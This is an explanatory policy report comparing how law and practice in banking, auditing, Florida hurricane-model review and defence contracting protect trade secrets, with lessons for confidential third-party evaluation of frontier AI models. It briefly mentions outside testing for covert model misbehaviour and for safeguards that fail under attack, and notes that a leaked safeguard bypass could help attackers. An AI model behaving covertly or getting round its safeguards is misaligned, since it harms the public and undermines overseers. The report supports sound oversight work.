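# Protecting Developers' Trade Secrets During Confidential Third-Party Review of AI Models

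## Trade secrets and what a reviewer of a frontier model might see

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, and outside organisations now test many of the models for dangerous abilities (such as helping with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon), covert misbehaviour, and safeguards that fail under attack. The testers include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. Some of this testing requires only the access a paying customer gets, but the rest requires internal material. The material that lets a reviewer check a developer's safety claims can also help a rival copy the developer's product.

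Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a standoff in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators go without information they need. Their paper grew out of workshops at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, so it reflects the developers' worries fairly directly.

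The usual solution is confidential review, in which the reviewer sees non-public information and accepts a duty not to disclose it. Banks, weapons makers and drug companies have been reviewed this way for decades. Whether the same methods would work for AI depends on what an AI developer could lose, and trade secret law covers most of that.

### What the law protects

The United States Code defines a trade secret in *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which includes the Defend Trade Secrets Act's 2016 changes. Almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify, on two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the test depended on what "the public" knew.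 It now depends on what people who could profit from the information know. In practice those people are competitors, so a training technique that every rival laboratory already uses does not qualify, even if the public has never heard of it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, uses a similar definition with three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

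This is a weaker right than a patent. Anyone may discover the same information independently or reverse-engineer a product they lawfully hold, though in Europe a contract can forbid the reverse engineering. The directive also excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, also excludes an employee's "personal skills, talents or abilities".

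AI developers still depend on trade secrecy because it is often their only legal protection, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) come from a mathematical process. Patents require a specific invention, but progress in AI comes mostly from better data curation, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Unlike copyright and patent protection, trade secret protection ends when the information is made public.

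A developer can disclose a trade secret without losing it if the recipient owes a duty of confidence. Under the American statute, someone who learns a secret under a duty to keep it, and then discloses or uses it without consent, has misappropriated it. The European rule treats a breach of a confidentiality agreement, or of any other duty not to disclose, in the same way. A developer who shows a training recipe to a reviewer under a non-disclosure agreement therefore keeps the trade secret and has a claim if the reviewer breaches that duty, but loses the right by showing the recipe to someone with no such duty.

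Publication does the same damage on a larger scale, and the directive's preamble says that the owner can never return to its earlier position. It also says that no court order should bind a defendant once the information has become public through no fault of its own. A rival that played no part in a leak could therefore keep using the leaked information.

The duty also has deliberate exceptions. European law treats disclosure as lawful where a statute requires or allows it. The directive gives statutory audits as an example, but recipients remain bound by any confidentiality obligations they have. Courts must also dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct to protect the general public interest. A reviewer who exposed a developer for falsifying safety tests might rely on this exception, but the directive does not affect contract law, so the developer could bring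 a separate claim under the non-disclosure agreement.

### When a government publishes what a firm handed over

A regulator, unlike a private reviewer, can compel a developer to hand over trade secrets, and it may later want to publish them. The leading U.S. Supreme Court case on whether it must then pay the owner is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. The law let the agency use the data to evaluate later applicants' products and disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

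The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property in this sense. Whether the government had taken it turned on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data, and the answer differed across three periods:

- Before 22 October 1972 the pesticide statute said nothing about disclosing such data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so disclosure took nothing.
- From then until 30 September 1978 the statute let companies mark material as a trade secret and barred the agency from revealing it. Disclosing that material could be a taking, unless the statute's arbitration scheme made good the loss.
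- After that date an amended statute warned companies that the public could see their safety data. Monsanto submitted with its eyes open, in exchange for permission to sell.

Justice O'Connor dissented on the earliest period, and her objection seems strong. A general criminal statute already punished officials who leaked trade secrets without legal authority, and she could not see why that gave companies less reason to expect secrecy than the milder wording of 1972. The majority wanted an express promise of secrecy. Even for the middle period, the Court did not forbid disclosure and held only that the government might owe money for it.

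Musser concludes from this that a legislature that may want to publish AI developers' submissions should not promise to keep them secret. Some scholars reply that the state cannot make a company surrender its property as a condition of a licence, and there are too few cases to settle the question. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* is the only case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. That statute made tobacco companies disclose their formulas without compensation, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was invalid.

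In December 2025 the AI developer xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argued in a motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any actual secret. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, which is gathering support for the law, expected a ruling before the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

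Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a company can claim secrecy far more easily for "nuts and bolts" detail, which a rival could copy directly, than for general descriptions. Hattingh also concedes to xAI that disclosing information only to a regulator might meet part of the public's need.

### What a developer has to lose

Hurel and colleagues divide the access an evaluator might have into seven kinds, from a model's answers to the power and cooling of the machines it runs on. How much confidentiality each item needs depends on who would want it and how easily it could be passed on.

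| What the developer protects | Who would gain from it | How portable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival or a hostile state could run the model without paying to train it, and could strip out its safeguards. | They are files, so a copy is perfect, but a very large copy is slow to move and needs serious hardware to run. |
| Code for training and running the model | Rivals could save engineering time. | The files are small, though they are worth less without people who understand them. |
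| Training data and methods | Rivals could repeat what worked, and saboteurs could plant bad data where the developer collects it. | Datasets are bulky; the recipe for filtering and mixing them may fit on a page. |
| Compute figures | Rivals and investors could estimate costs, efficiency and plans. | A person can remember a number. |
| Raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers) | Rivals could train a cheaper model to imitate the reasoning. | It is plain text, and most of its value lies in having a great deal of it. |
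| Safeguard designs | Attackers could look for ways around them. | A working bypass may fit in a short message. |
| Unreleased capabilities | Rivals could redirect their own research, and investors could trade on the news. | One sentence is enough. |

Several of the most sensitive items, such as a compute figure or the fact that a method worked, are small enough to memorise. Locked rooms and copying limits do much to protect the weights but little to protect these. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, raise the related worry that a reviewer who works for several developers could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. The law offers limited help because it is hard to distinguish a secret from a person's general skill.

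It is also hard to prove that a person took a secret with them and that someone else is to blame. A San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal its secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That case concerned an employee, but a developer suing over what a reviewer remembered would probably find its claim no easier to prove.

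Some secrets also leak through ordinary use of a model. Anyone who can query a model can use its answers to train a smaller imitation, a technique called distillation. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its words can also reveal its size and parts of its architecture. A fair account of what a review puts at risk would exclude whatever the developer's customers could already extract.

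### Three reasons for holding something back

Information can be "confidential" because a rival would profit from it, because someone could do harm with it, or because it would make the developer look bad. Charnock and colleagues group the last two reasons in a single sentence, which mentions both classifier weaknesses that "could aid adversaries if leaked" and behaviour that could damage a company's reputation. To tell the reasons apart, it helps to ask who would act differently if they learned the information. The reason is commercial value if that is a competitor, danger if it is an attacker, and probably embarrassment if it is a customer, a voter or a regulator.

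The Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of loss in a footnote to *Monsanto*. An owner loses a trade secret when publishing its data lets a competitor improve its own product, but has no constitutional claim when publishing reveals harmful side effects and sales fall because the product is worth less than customers thought. The 1978 pesticide amendments made a similar distinction, opening safety data to the public while mostly shielding manufacturing processes.

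European law is less clear. Under the directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, and a developer could try to argue that this covers an unfavorable test result. The exception for revealing misconduct would defeat some of these arguments but not all, because a model can behave badly without anyone having done wrong.

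Dangerous information needs to be handled separately from trade secrets, since trade-secret law protects owners from competitors and has little to do with protecting the public from attackers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The danger is a good reason to keep these details out of a public report, but a poor reason to keep them from a properly vetted reviewer. It can also pass, since describing a hole in a safeguard may do little harm once the developer has fixed it. Disputes over redaction, the removal of passages before others read a report, are often about whether the developer is really withholding a passage to protect a trade secret or to prevent harm.

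### Access to a model, access to a company

Reviewers describe their access to a model with terms from software testing. With black-box access, they send inputs and see only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the model's word probabilities or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access lets them see all of the model's weights and internals.

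Papers define white-, grey- and black-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training of the model) as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who build on the same taxonomy, count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also sometimes include chains of thought in black-box access, whereas Hurel and colleagues place raw chains of thought one level higher. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to server logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. A developer who offers "grey-box access" therefore commits to very little unless the offer lists what that includes.

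A reviewer can have white-box access without a copy of the weights, because they can run some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Experiments are needed to determine how deep a reviewer's access must be. A reviewer with only black-box access may still have extensive documentation of the model's training data and safeguards, which is why Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model separately from access to it.

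Brundage and colleagues would have reviewers examine the company as well as the model. A model can pass its tests while its developer guards the weights carelessly, uses a riskier model internally, or overrules its safety staff. To check for these problems, a reviewer would read governance records, trace how the firm allocates its computing power, and interview employees. The reviewer might learn the firm's plans for the next year without access to the weights, and a rival might value those plans nearly as much as the weights.

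### Five questions about any arrangement

The answers to five questions describe a confidential review in any industry more usefully than labels such as "grey-box" or "audit", which specify little.

1. Who may see the information? It might be a whole organisation, a few named people, or only people whom a government has vetted.
2. Where may they see it? They might use their own computers, the developer's interface, or a supervised room on the developer's premises.
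3. What may leave? Notes, test results, model outputs and files carry different risks, and someone has to check them on the way out.
4. What does the public get to read, and who decides? Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for boards and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.
5. What happens after a breach?

Existing law remedies leaks mostly with court orders and money. A European court can order a leaker to stop and can base damages on the royalty a licence would have cost. Those damages may be fair compensation for a stolen data-filtering method, but they don't retrieve copied weights. If a leaked way to bypass a model's safeguards helps someone carry out an attack, the people hurt will not be parties to the contract between the developer and the reviewer.

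## Financial rules: bank examiners, company auditors and reviewers of proprietary models

Finance has practised confidential review for longer than most industries, on widely varying terms. Bank examiners work for the government and can demand to see nearly anything. Company auditors are private firms paid by the companies they audit. In Florida, a small public commission reviews commercial hurricane models, whose trade secrets, like those of AI models, are largely software.

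### Bank examination

The U.S. Code lets federal examiners examine "all the affairs of the bank" and put people under oath. It makes no exception for trade secrets. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, do most of this work.

The OCC stations resident examiners at the largest banks, where they work in the bank's offices all year. An examiner who spends years among bankers may come to think like them or hope for a job there. Federal law therefore bars a senior examiner from taking paid work at the bank for a year after leaving the agency. This rule addresses favouritism but does little to prevent leaks, because the examiner may join a rival bank immediately. Only the duty of confidence then protects what the examiner remembers. Charnock and colleagues raised the same problem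 about AI reviewers who serve several developers.

Bank examiners do not review everything they have the power to see. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

In July 2026, the agencies also committed to restricting how they send and store the most sensitive material, and to using alternatives such as on-site review (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if its data is compromised. As Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, that promise is in an unenforceable memo, while a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report serious breaches of their own. Since banks cannot refuse to hand over the data, the regulators' weaker duty is hard to defend.

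Bank examinations produce mostly paperwork, which has its own legal category, confidential supervisory information. This category generally covers examination records and correspondence that the bank examination privilege protects, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Both the examiner and the bank must keep this information confidential. Under the FDIC's current rule, a bank generally needs the agency's approval before showing it to certain outsiders (Orrick, 2026). A bank therefore can't publish its examination results, whether to advertise them or to complain about them.

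In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and OCC proposed letting banks share this material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking each time. The OCC took comments until 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. Under the OCC's proposal, the restrictions would not cover information that a bank created for its own business purposes, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. The restrictions mainly protect communications between bank and supervisor, so protection for a bank's commercial secrets depends on other laws, such as the general criminal statute on officials who leak trade secrets.

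Bank examination reports are normally confidential, but a provision reprinted by the Federal Reserve lets the Comptroller publish one, after 90 days' notice to the bank, if the bank has not satisfied the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. *18 USC 1906* makes it a crime for an examiner to disclose borrowers' names or loan collateral to unauthorised people. Criminal penalties have not deterred everyone. A Goldman Sachs banker obtained confidential Federal Reserve documents through a former colleague there.

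A company that shows a lawyer's memo to an outsider usually loses the legal privilege that lets it withhold the memo from opponents in court. Congress removed that risk for banks in a provision known as section 1828(x), which says that giving privileged material to a banking supervisor does not waive the privilege against anyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that a bank would otherwise have to choose between making a mandatory disclosure and keeping its privilege. States have copied the idea; the New Hampshire General Court's *Privileges Not Affected by Disclosure*, for example, preserves the privilege against any person other than the agency that received the material.

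The banking agencies maintain that they can demand privileged documents, but the legal memorandum *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that examination powers do not extend that far. The no-waiver rule is useful under either view, because it lets banks disclose documents voluntarily without waiving privilege as to third parties. A private AI reviewer cannot offer similar protection by contract, since a contract with the developer does not bind a third party who later sues the developer.

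### Company audits

A listed American company must publish accounts that an independent accounting firm has audited. The auditors see contracts, forecasts, payroll and unannounced deals, partly on the client's premises and partly on their own systems. They keep their working papers for seven years, so copies of sensitive material routinely leave the client.

Auditors' professional duties are the main protection for a company's secrets. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants forbids members from disclosing confidential client information without the client's consent, with exceptions for subpoenas and official reviews of the auditor's work. An accountant who breaks the rule can lose the licence to practise, and the client can sue. Rival companies still often hire the same audit firm, and economists have studied whether secrets pass between them through the firm.

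The public gets a short audit opinion in largely standard wording. An auditor who finds an illegal act can't simply publish the finding, but must report it to the board of directors if the act is material and management fails to deal with it. The company must then inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and if it won't, the auditor must.

Auditors can't check everything, so they also rely on management representations, which are formal written statements that the chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign at the end of the audit. Management confirms, for instance, that it has handed over all financial records and disclosed any fraud it knows about. Under American auditing standards, these statements supplement other evidence but can't replace it. A company that refuses to sign can't get a clean opinion, and officers who knowingly mislead an auditor break securities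 law.

An AI developer could sign a similar statement, for example that it has shown the reviewer every dangerous-capability test it ran. Signing would make the developer liable for lying but wouldn't help the reviewer detect the lie. Brundage and colleagues account for this limit in a scale of four assurance levels for AI audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company says, and only at the top can the auditor rule out serious deception. They judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

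After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC, to oversee auditors. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and has access to their working papers, so its inspectors can also see the secrets of the firms' clients. Its public reports describe faulty audits without naming the audited companies.

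The law treats criticisms of an audit firm's quality control differently. They stay out of the public report, and the PCAOB may publish them only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. The argument for this is that firms cooperate more and fix more problems when doing so keeps the criticisms private. The drawback is that investors do not know for at least a year that an auditor's controls are weak. The delay can be much longer. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008. To improve its inspection results, KPMG obtained leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check.

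In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to move the PCAOB's duties to the SEC, but the provision was dropped from the budget bill in the Senate and the board remained a separate body. Brundage and colleagues still used it as their model in January 2026 when they proposed an "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke a reviewer's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval.

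### How Florida reviews hurricane models

Insurers in Florida set home insurance rates with the help of computer models that simulate many hurricanes and the damage they would do. The few organisations that build these models don't want rivals to see how they work, but the state wants to know that the models don't overstate or understate losses. According to the Florida Senate, if a model's internals were all public, anyone could replicate it and the vendor would lose its entire value.

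The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. Its twelve members are officials, actuaries and university experts. An insurer seeking state approval for its rates must use methods the commission has accepted, without adjusting them.

Florida also has strict open-government laws, which nearly made the review impossible. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) explains that modellers would not discuss their secrets at public meetings, because competitors sat in the audience or could read the transcript. They were willing to reveal everything if the information stayed confidential and under their control. In 2005 the legislature exempted these secrets from the public-records and public-meetings laws, and the commission built its present procedure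 around that exemption.

The procedure starts with published standards. The commission revises them every odd-numbered year, at meetings where modellers, insurers and the public can comment. It adopted the current set on 28 October 2025, which gave modellers a year to prepare before the deadline of 1 November 2026. The standards cover general matters such as staff qualifications, as well as meteorology, statistics, the vulnerability of buildings, actuarial calculation and software. Most come with disclosures, which the modeller answers in writing, and audit items, which reviewers check in person.

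Each modeller then files a submission that answers every standard separately. Specialists in each field must sign certifications, much as managers sign representations for an auditor. The commission designed the disclosures so that modellers can complete them without revealing trade secrets, and a modeller may not respond to one by only promising to show reviewers the details later. A few forms may be left out of the public document, including one on how storm shutters and similar measures change the expected damage. A modeller that fails to correct a deficient submission in time must wait for the next cycle. The commission posts the final submissions of accepted models on its website.

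A professional team will visit the modellers from January to April 2027. Its members are outside specialists in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. A state agency hires them on contracts with a confidentiality clause that the modellers have accepted. The team sends its questions in advance so the modeller can have the right people and files ready. For example, before a March 2025 visit to Moody's, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) asked the company to discuss the use of AI, which the current standards cover.

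On site, the team can inspect data and code and ask for the insurance claims behind the model's damage estimates. It also supervises live tests of the model. The commission requires live runs because a modeller could otherwise recalibrate the model to produce desirable results. Team members may react to a correction the modeller proposes, but they may not tell the modeller how to fix a fault.

Detailed rules govern what leaves the building. Reviewers may take notes only in a workbook supplied by the state or on the modeller's materials. The modeller then removes any workbook page that it considers to contain a trade secret. State staff seal those pages in an envelope, with the team leader's signature across the seal, and store it for the commission. Team members bring their own computers, with internet access, and at the end must attest that they have deleted all secret files and notes and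 emptied the recycle bin. That last step depends on their honesty, since emptying a recycle bin often leaves recoverable data, and it suits slides and notes better than it would suit a model's weights.

Before leaving, the team gives the modeller a draft of its report. The modeller may correct factual errors and strike out trade secrets, but two rules limit how far it can use this to soften the findings:

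- If the two sides dispute a fact, the passage stays in, with the opening words "In the opinion of the Professional Team".
- If they dispute whether something is a trade secret, the passage leaves the public version but goes into a sealed envelope, and the commission reads it.

The final report must also state where the team removed proprietary information. The modeller can therefore withhold a passage from the public merely by calling it secret, but the commission members who vote can still see it. AI developers and their reviewers could adopt this rule with little effort if they had someone to fill the commission's role.

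The commission next meets each modeller in a closed meeting. Only commissioners, their staff, the professional team and the modeller's people may attend. Staff check the telephone lines and microphones, and participants give up their phones and laptops. The modeller hands out eighteen numbered copies of its presentation and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves. It must show a long list of items from the on-site review. If it shows something significantly different from what the team saw, the commission suspends the review until the team has examined the new material. The commissioners question the modeller, and the team attends to confirm that the answers match what it saw on site.

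Since 2010 the law has required an electronic recording of every closed session, but the public may not hear the recording. The commissioners may discuss only trade secrets in these sessions and may not vote. A modeller must still withhold anything that its contracts with third parties forbid it to disclose, which leaves a gap in the review.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology decides in public whether to accept a model. The modeller explains how the model meets each standard, and the commission does not accept a bare assertion as evidence. Members then vote by roll call while a court reporter records the proceedings. A model fails if it does not get a majority on every standard, though the modeller has thirty days to appeal. The public can see how each member voted but has to trust the commissioners about the evidence they reviewed in closed session.

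Acceptance under the 2025 standards lasts until November 2029 and applies only to the exact version under review. If a modeller discovers that its clients are using a version that differs in any way, it must notify the commission without delay and report the effect. A difference falls in the most serious class if it changes expected losses by more than 1 per cent in any five-digit ZIP code.

The commission's rules on breaches mostly restate ordinary law. A modeller can sue to recover its losses and the leaker's gains, and deliberate theft of a trade secret is a felony in Florida.

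Models from six organisations met the previous (2023) standards, and one modeller's products have passed under every set since 1996. Modellers evidently find the terms tolerable, though a company that declined review could no longer have its models used in Florida's rate filings. There is less evidence on whether the review catches serious faults. The most useful lesson for AI is that outsiders can examine code and data closely without taking a copy away.

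### Regulation AT and the traders' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, also tried and failed to gain access to secret software. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated trading. The rules would have required firms, among other things, to keep a repository of their source code and open it to CFTC or Justice Department officials on request, like ordinary business records. The officials would not have needed a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court.

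Supporters of access argued that a faulty algorithm can disrupt a market in seconds, and that trading records show which orders it sent but not why. Firms rewrite their code constantly, so the version that caused trouble may be gone by the time an investigator asks for it. Supporters also saw no good reason to treat code differently from the other records that regulated firms already had to open to inspection.

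Trading firms replied that code is unlike other records because it contains the strategy itself, including trades the firm has yet to make. Anyone who obtained the code could copy the strategy or trade against it. The firms doubted the government could keep the code safe, and hackers had just stolen the personnel files of millions of federal workers. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected above all to the loss of the subpoena, which lets an owner contest or narrow a demand before handing anything over.

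The CFTC softened its proposal in November 2016 by requiring a vote of the commissioners before staff could see source code, whether by subpoena or through a procedure called a special call. Giancarlo voted against this version too, because a special call would still let staff get code without a subpoena. In June 2020, under a new chairman, Heath Tarbert, the agency withdrew both versions. It now opposed the detailed requirements and the registration of more firms, as well as the source-code provisions. It instead adopted broad principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruption by electronic traders. It can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm.

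Florida's modellers accept code inspection and futures traders fought it, probably because the terms differed. A modeller applies for an approval it wants, knows which standards the reviewers will apply and when they will leave, and keeps control of the copies. Regulation AT would have given traders no approval in return, and an official could have asked for the code at any time, for reasons the firm could not challenge beforehand. Traders' secrets may also lose their value faster, because a rival who learns a trading strategy can wipe out its profits within days.

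### What these arrangements depend on

In each of the working arrangements, a firm that refuses review loses something it needs. A national bank can't refuse its examiners, a listed company needs audited accounts, and a hurricane modeller needs the commission's acceptance to serve insurers who file rates in Florida. AI developers that give outsiders deep access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues describe. These developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

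An accountant who leaks a client's secrets can lose a licence worth far more than most secrets would sell for, and a bank examiner who leaks them risks prosecution. AI evaluators have no licence to lose, which is why Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme.

Reviewers also need stable standards. Florida keeps its standards fixed for two years, and accounting rules change slowly enough for auditors to learn them. Brundage and colleagues warn that the findings of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Florida's requirement to report every difference would heavily burden a developer that updates its product every week.

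Finally, confidential review requires enough qualified people. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) listed five of its twelve seats as vacant in August, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The professional team can supply much of the missing knowledge, but it has no vote. The commission needs seven members present to make a decision, and it had exactly seven. Unless the state fills some of the seats, a single absence will prevent the votes due from May 2027.

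## Defence rules: cleared reviewers, source-code inspection and managed access

A missile maker's files hold both state secrets, such as the weapon's true range, and company secrets, such as its method of bonding the motor casing. Separate laws protect the two kinds. The government classifies the range, and anyone reading it needs a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a work-related need to see it. The company can't have its bonding method classified just to keep it from competitors, so it relies on contracts, markings and trade secret law. Even an official with the highest clearance has no right to give the method to another manufacturer.

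Most of an AI developer's secrets are commercial, so the defence rules on contractors' proprietary data are a closer comparison than those on classified information. Security clearances still matter because governments sometimes choose cleared people to read a company's secrets.

### Restrictive markings

The US Defense Department buys goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its own supplement, the DFARS. Under the DFARS clause *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), what the department may do with a contractor's technical data depends mainly on who paid for the work. If the government paid for everything, it can use and share the data as it likes. If the government and the company split the cost, the government can share the data for government purposes, usually for five years, and after that for any purpose. If the company paid for everything, the government gets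 only "limited rights", which let officials use the data within the government but not pass it on without the company's written permission, except in a few cases such as emergency repairs.

The government gets unlimited rights in descriptions of an item's size, function and performance, and in the data it needs to operate and maintain the item, regardless of who paid to develop it. Detailed manufacturing data stay protected. Hattingh made much the same distinction in xAI's case, between general descriptions and "nuts and bolts".

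A company can lose protection for its data by failing to mark it. It must put a prescribed legend on every page that contains restricted data and, if only part of a page needs protection, circle or underline that part. The government presumes it has unlimited rights in anything unmarked. A company that omits the legend has six months to ask permission to add it at its own expense, and must show that the omission was accidental.

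A company must list the restricted data in an attachment to the contract, with a reason for each restriction, rather than simply marking everything as restricted. Officials can demand enough information to check these claims. An AI developer could do the same for a reviewer with little effort, noting beside each restricted passage whether it is worried about competitors, attackers or bad publicity.

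Boeing marked data with a notice that readers outside the government needed written permission from Boeing or the government. A military contract appeals board rejected the notice because it matched none of the prescribed legends. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a court reversed that ruling and held that a company may add its own markings to restrict third parties as long as they do not affect the government's rights.

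### Advisers who read rivals' data

The department also hires firms to help it oversee its manufacturers, and these support contractors often need the manufacturers' data. A firm qualifies only if it has no affiliation with the main contractor, that contractor's immediate subcontractors, or any direct competitor of theirs. A further clause, the DFARS's *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025), sets out its duties:

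- It may use the data only to advise the government on the programme in question, and never to compete for a contract, public or private.
- It must make sure that the data's owner learns of the access within 30 days.
- It must sign a non-disclosure agreement with the owner if the owner asks for one, though neither side can add terms without the other's consent.
- If it breaks these duties, it may face criminal or civil action by the government, and the owner can sue it directly.

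The manufacturer's right to sue the adviser is worth copying. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the manufacturer has no contract with the adviser unless it asks for one. The clause therefore names the manufacturer as a beneficiary of the adviser's promises to the government. In exchange, the manufacturer releases the government from liability for disclosures that follow the rules. If a public AI institute hired a private evaluator, the same wording would let the developer sue the evaluator.

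According to a 2013 rule notice in the Federal Register, these duties bind the adviser before it receives anything. But under the DFARS section on access to proprietary information, the official in charge of the contract doesn't have to collect the non-disclosure agreements or check that they are properly signed, so the owner has to protect itself.

Civilian agencies follow a similar principle. Under the FAR's *Obtaining access to proprietary information*, a firm that sees other companies' secrets while advising the government must agree with those companies to protect the secrets. In the FAR's 2002 text, this duty lasts as long as the information remains proprietary, which suits a training recipe better than a fixed term would.

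The government has struggled to write anything fuller. It withdrew one proposed rule on advisers' conflicts of interest in 2021 and proposed another in the Federal Register (2025). According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the new proposal would have defined three conflicts that courts already recognised: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity, and biased ground rules. An AI evaluator could have the first if it read one developer's plans while working for another, the second if it graded a model it had helped to build, and the third if it wrote a standard that its own product met. When the government rewrote this part of the FAR, it left the proposal out. The Pentagon began applying the rewritten FAR and a rewritten DFARS on 1 February 2026, before it had finished formal rulemaking (*DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*), so details may still change.

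### Research centres that may not compete

The Defense Department sponsors ten federally funded research and development centres. It committed about $2 billion a year to them from 2013 to 2018, according to *Federal Research* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Universities, non-profits or separate units of private firms run such centres. The RAND Corporation runs three of the ten, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, which develops radar.

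The FAR's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* allows a centre to see suppliers' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor could not. Manufacturers can accept this because the centre won't make a competing product. The older text says only that it is "not the Government's intent" for a centre to use its access to compete with industry. The rewritten version, *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), says centres "must not" do so. The FAR also requires each centre's agreement with its sponsor to bar it from bidding against other firms for federal work, except for contracts to run a research centre. These agreements last at most five years, and the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre before renewing. A centre that misused a supplier's data would risk losing the role it was set up to perform.

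The prohibition doesn't cover the other business of the organisation that runs the centre. An AI evaluator could close that gap by promising that neither it nor its parent would train or sell competing models.

The centres' special status was less useful than it appeared, because the Trade Secrets Act, the general criminal statute against official leaks, also covered sharing data with them. Researchers therefore usually had to get permission from each company whose data they wanted. In 2017 one centre, the Software Engineering Institute, sent contractors about a hundred requests for access to software data that the department already held. The contractors had nothing to gain by replying, and none did, so the centre finished its report without the updated data.

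Congress authorised a three-year pilot, which began in December 2017. It let officials share such data directly with the centres, and each researcher signed one non-disclosure agreement for the pilot instead of one with each data owner. In return, the centres and their staff accepted ethics rules like those for government employees, including financial disclosure, and agreed to be subject to the Trade Secrets Act.

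For *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020), GAO reviewed the pilot's records up to September 2019, interviewed all ten centres and examined six projects in detail. It chose mostly completed projects, with at least one from each centre that had enrolled a project by the end of 2018, so the sample isn't representative. Six of the ten centres had joined the pilot and enrolled 33 projects, about 1.5 per cent of the 2,099 they had under way. Eleven of the 33 were complete, ten were continuing and one was on hold. The other eleven had left the pilot after the researchers found that they didn't need the data or could get it without the pilot. The four centres that didn't join already had workable arrangements for getting data, such as a clause requiring the Air Force's space contractors to share data with the centre that advises on them.

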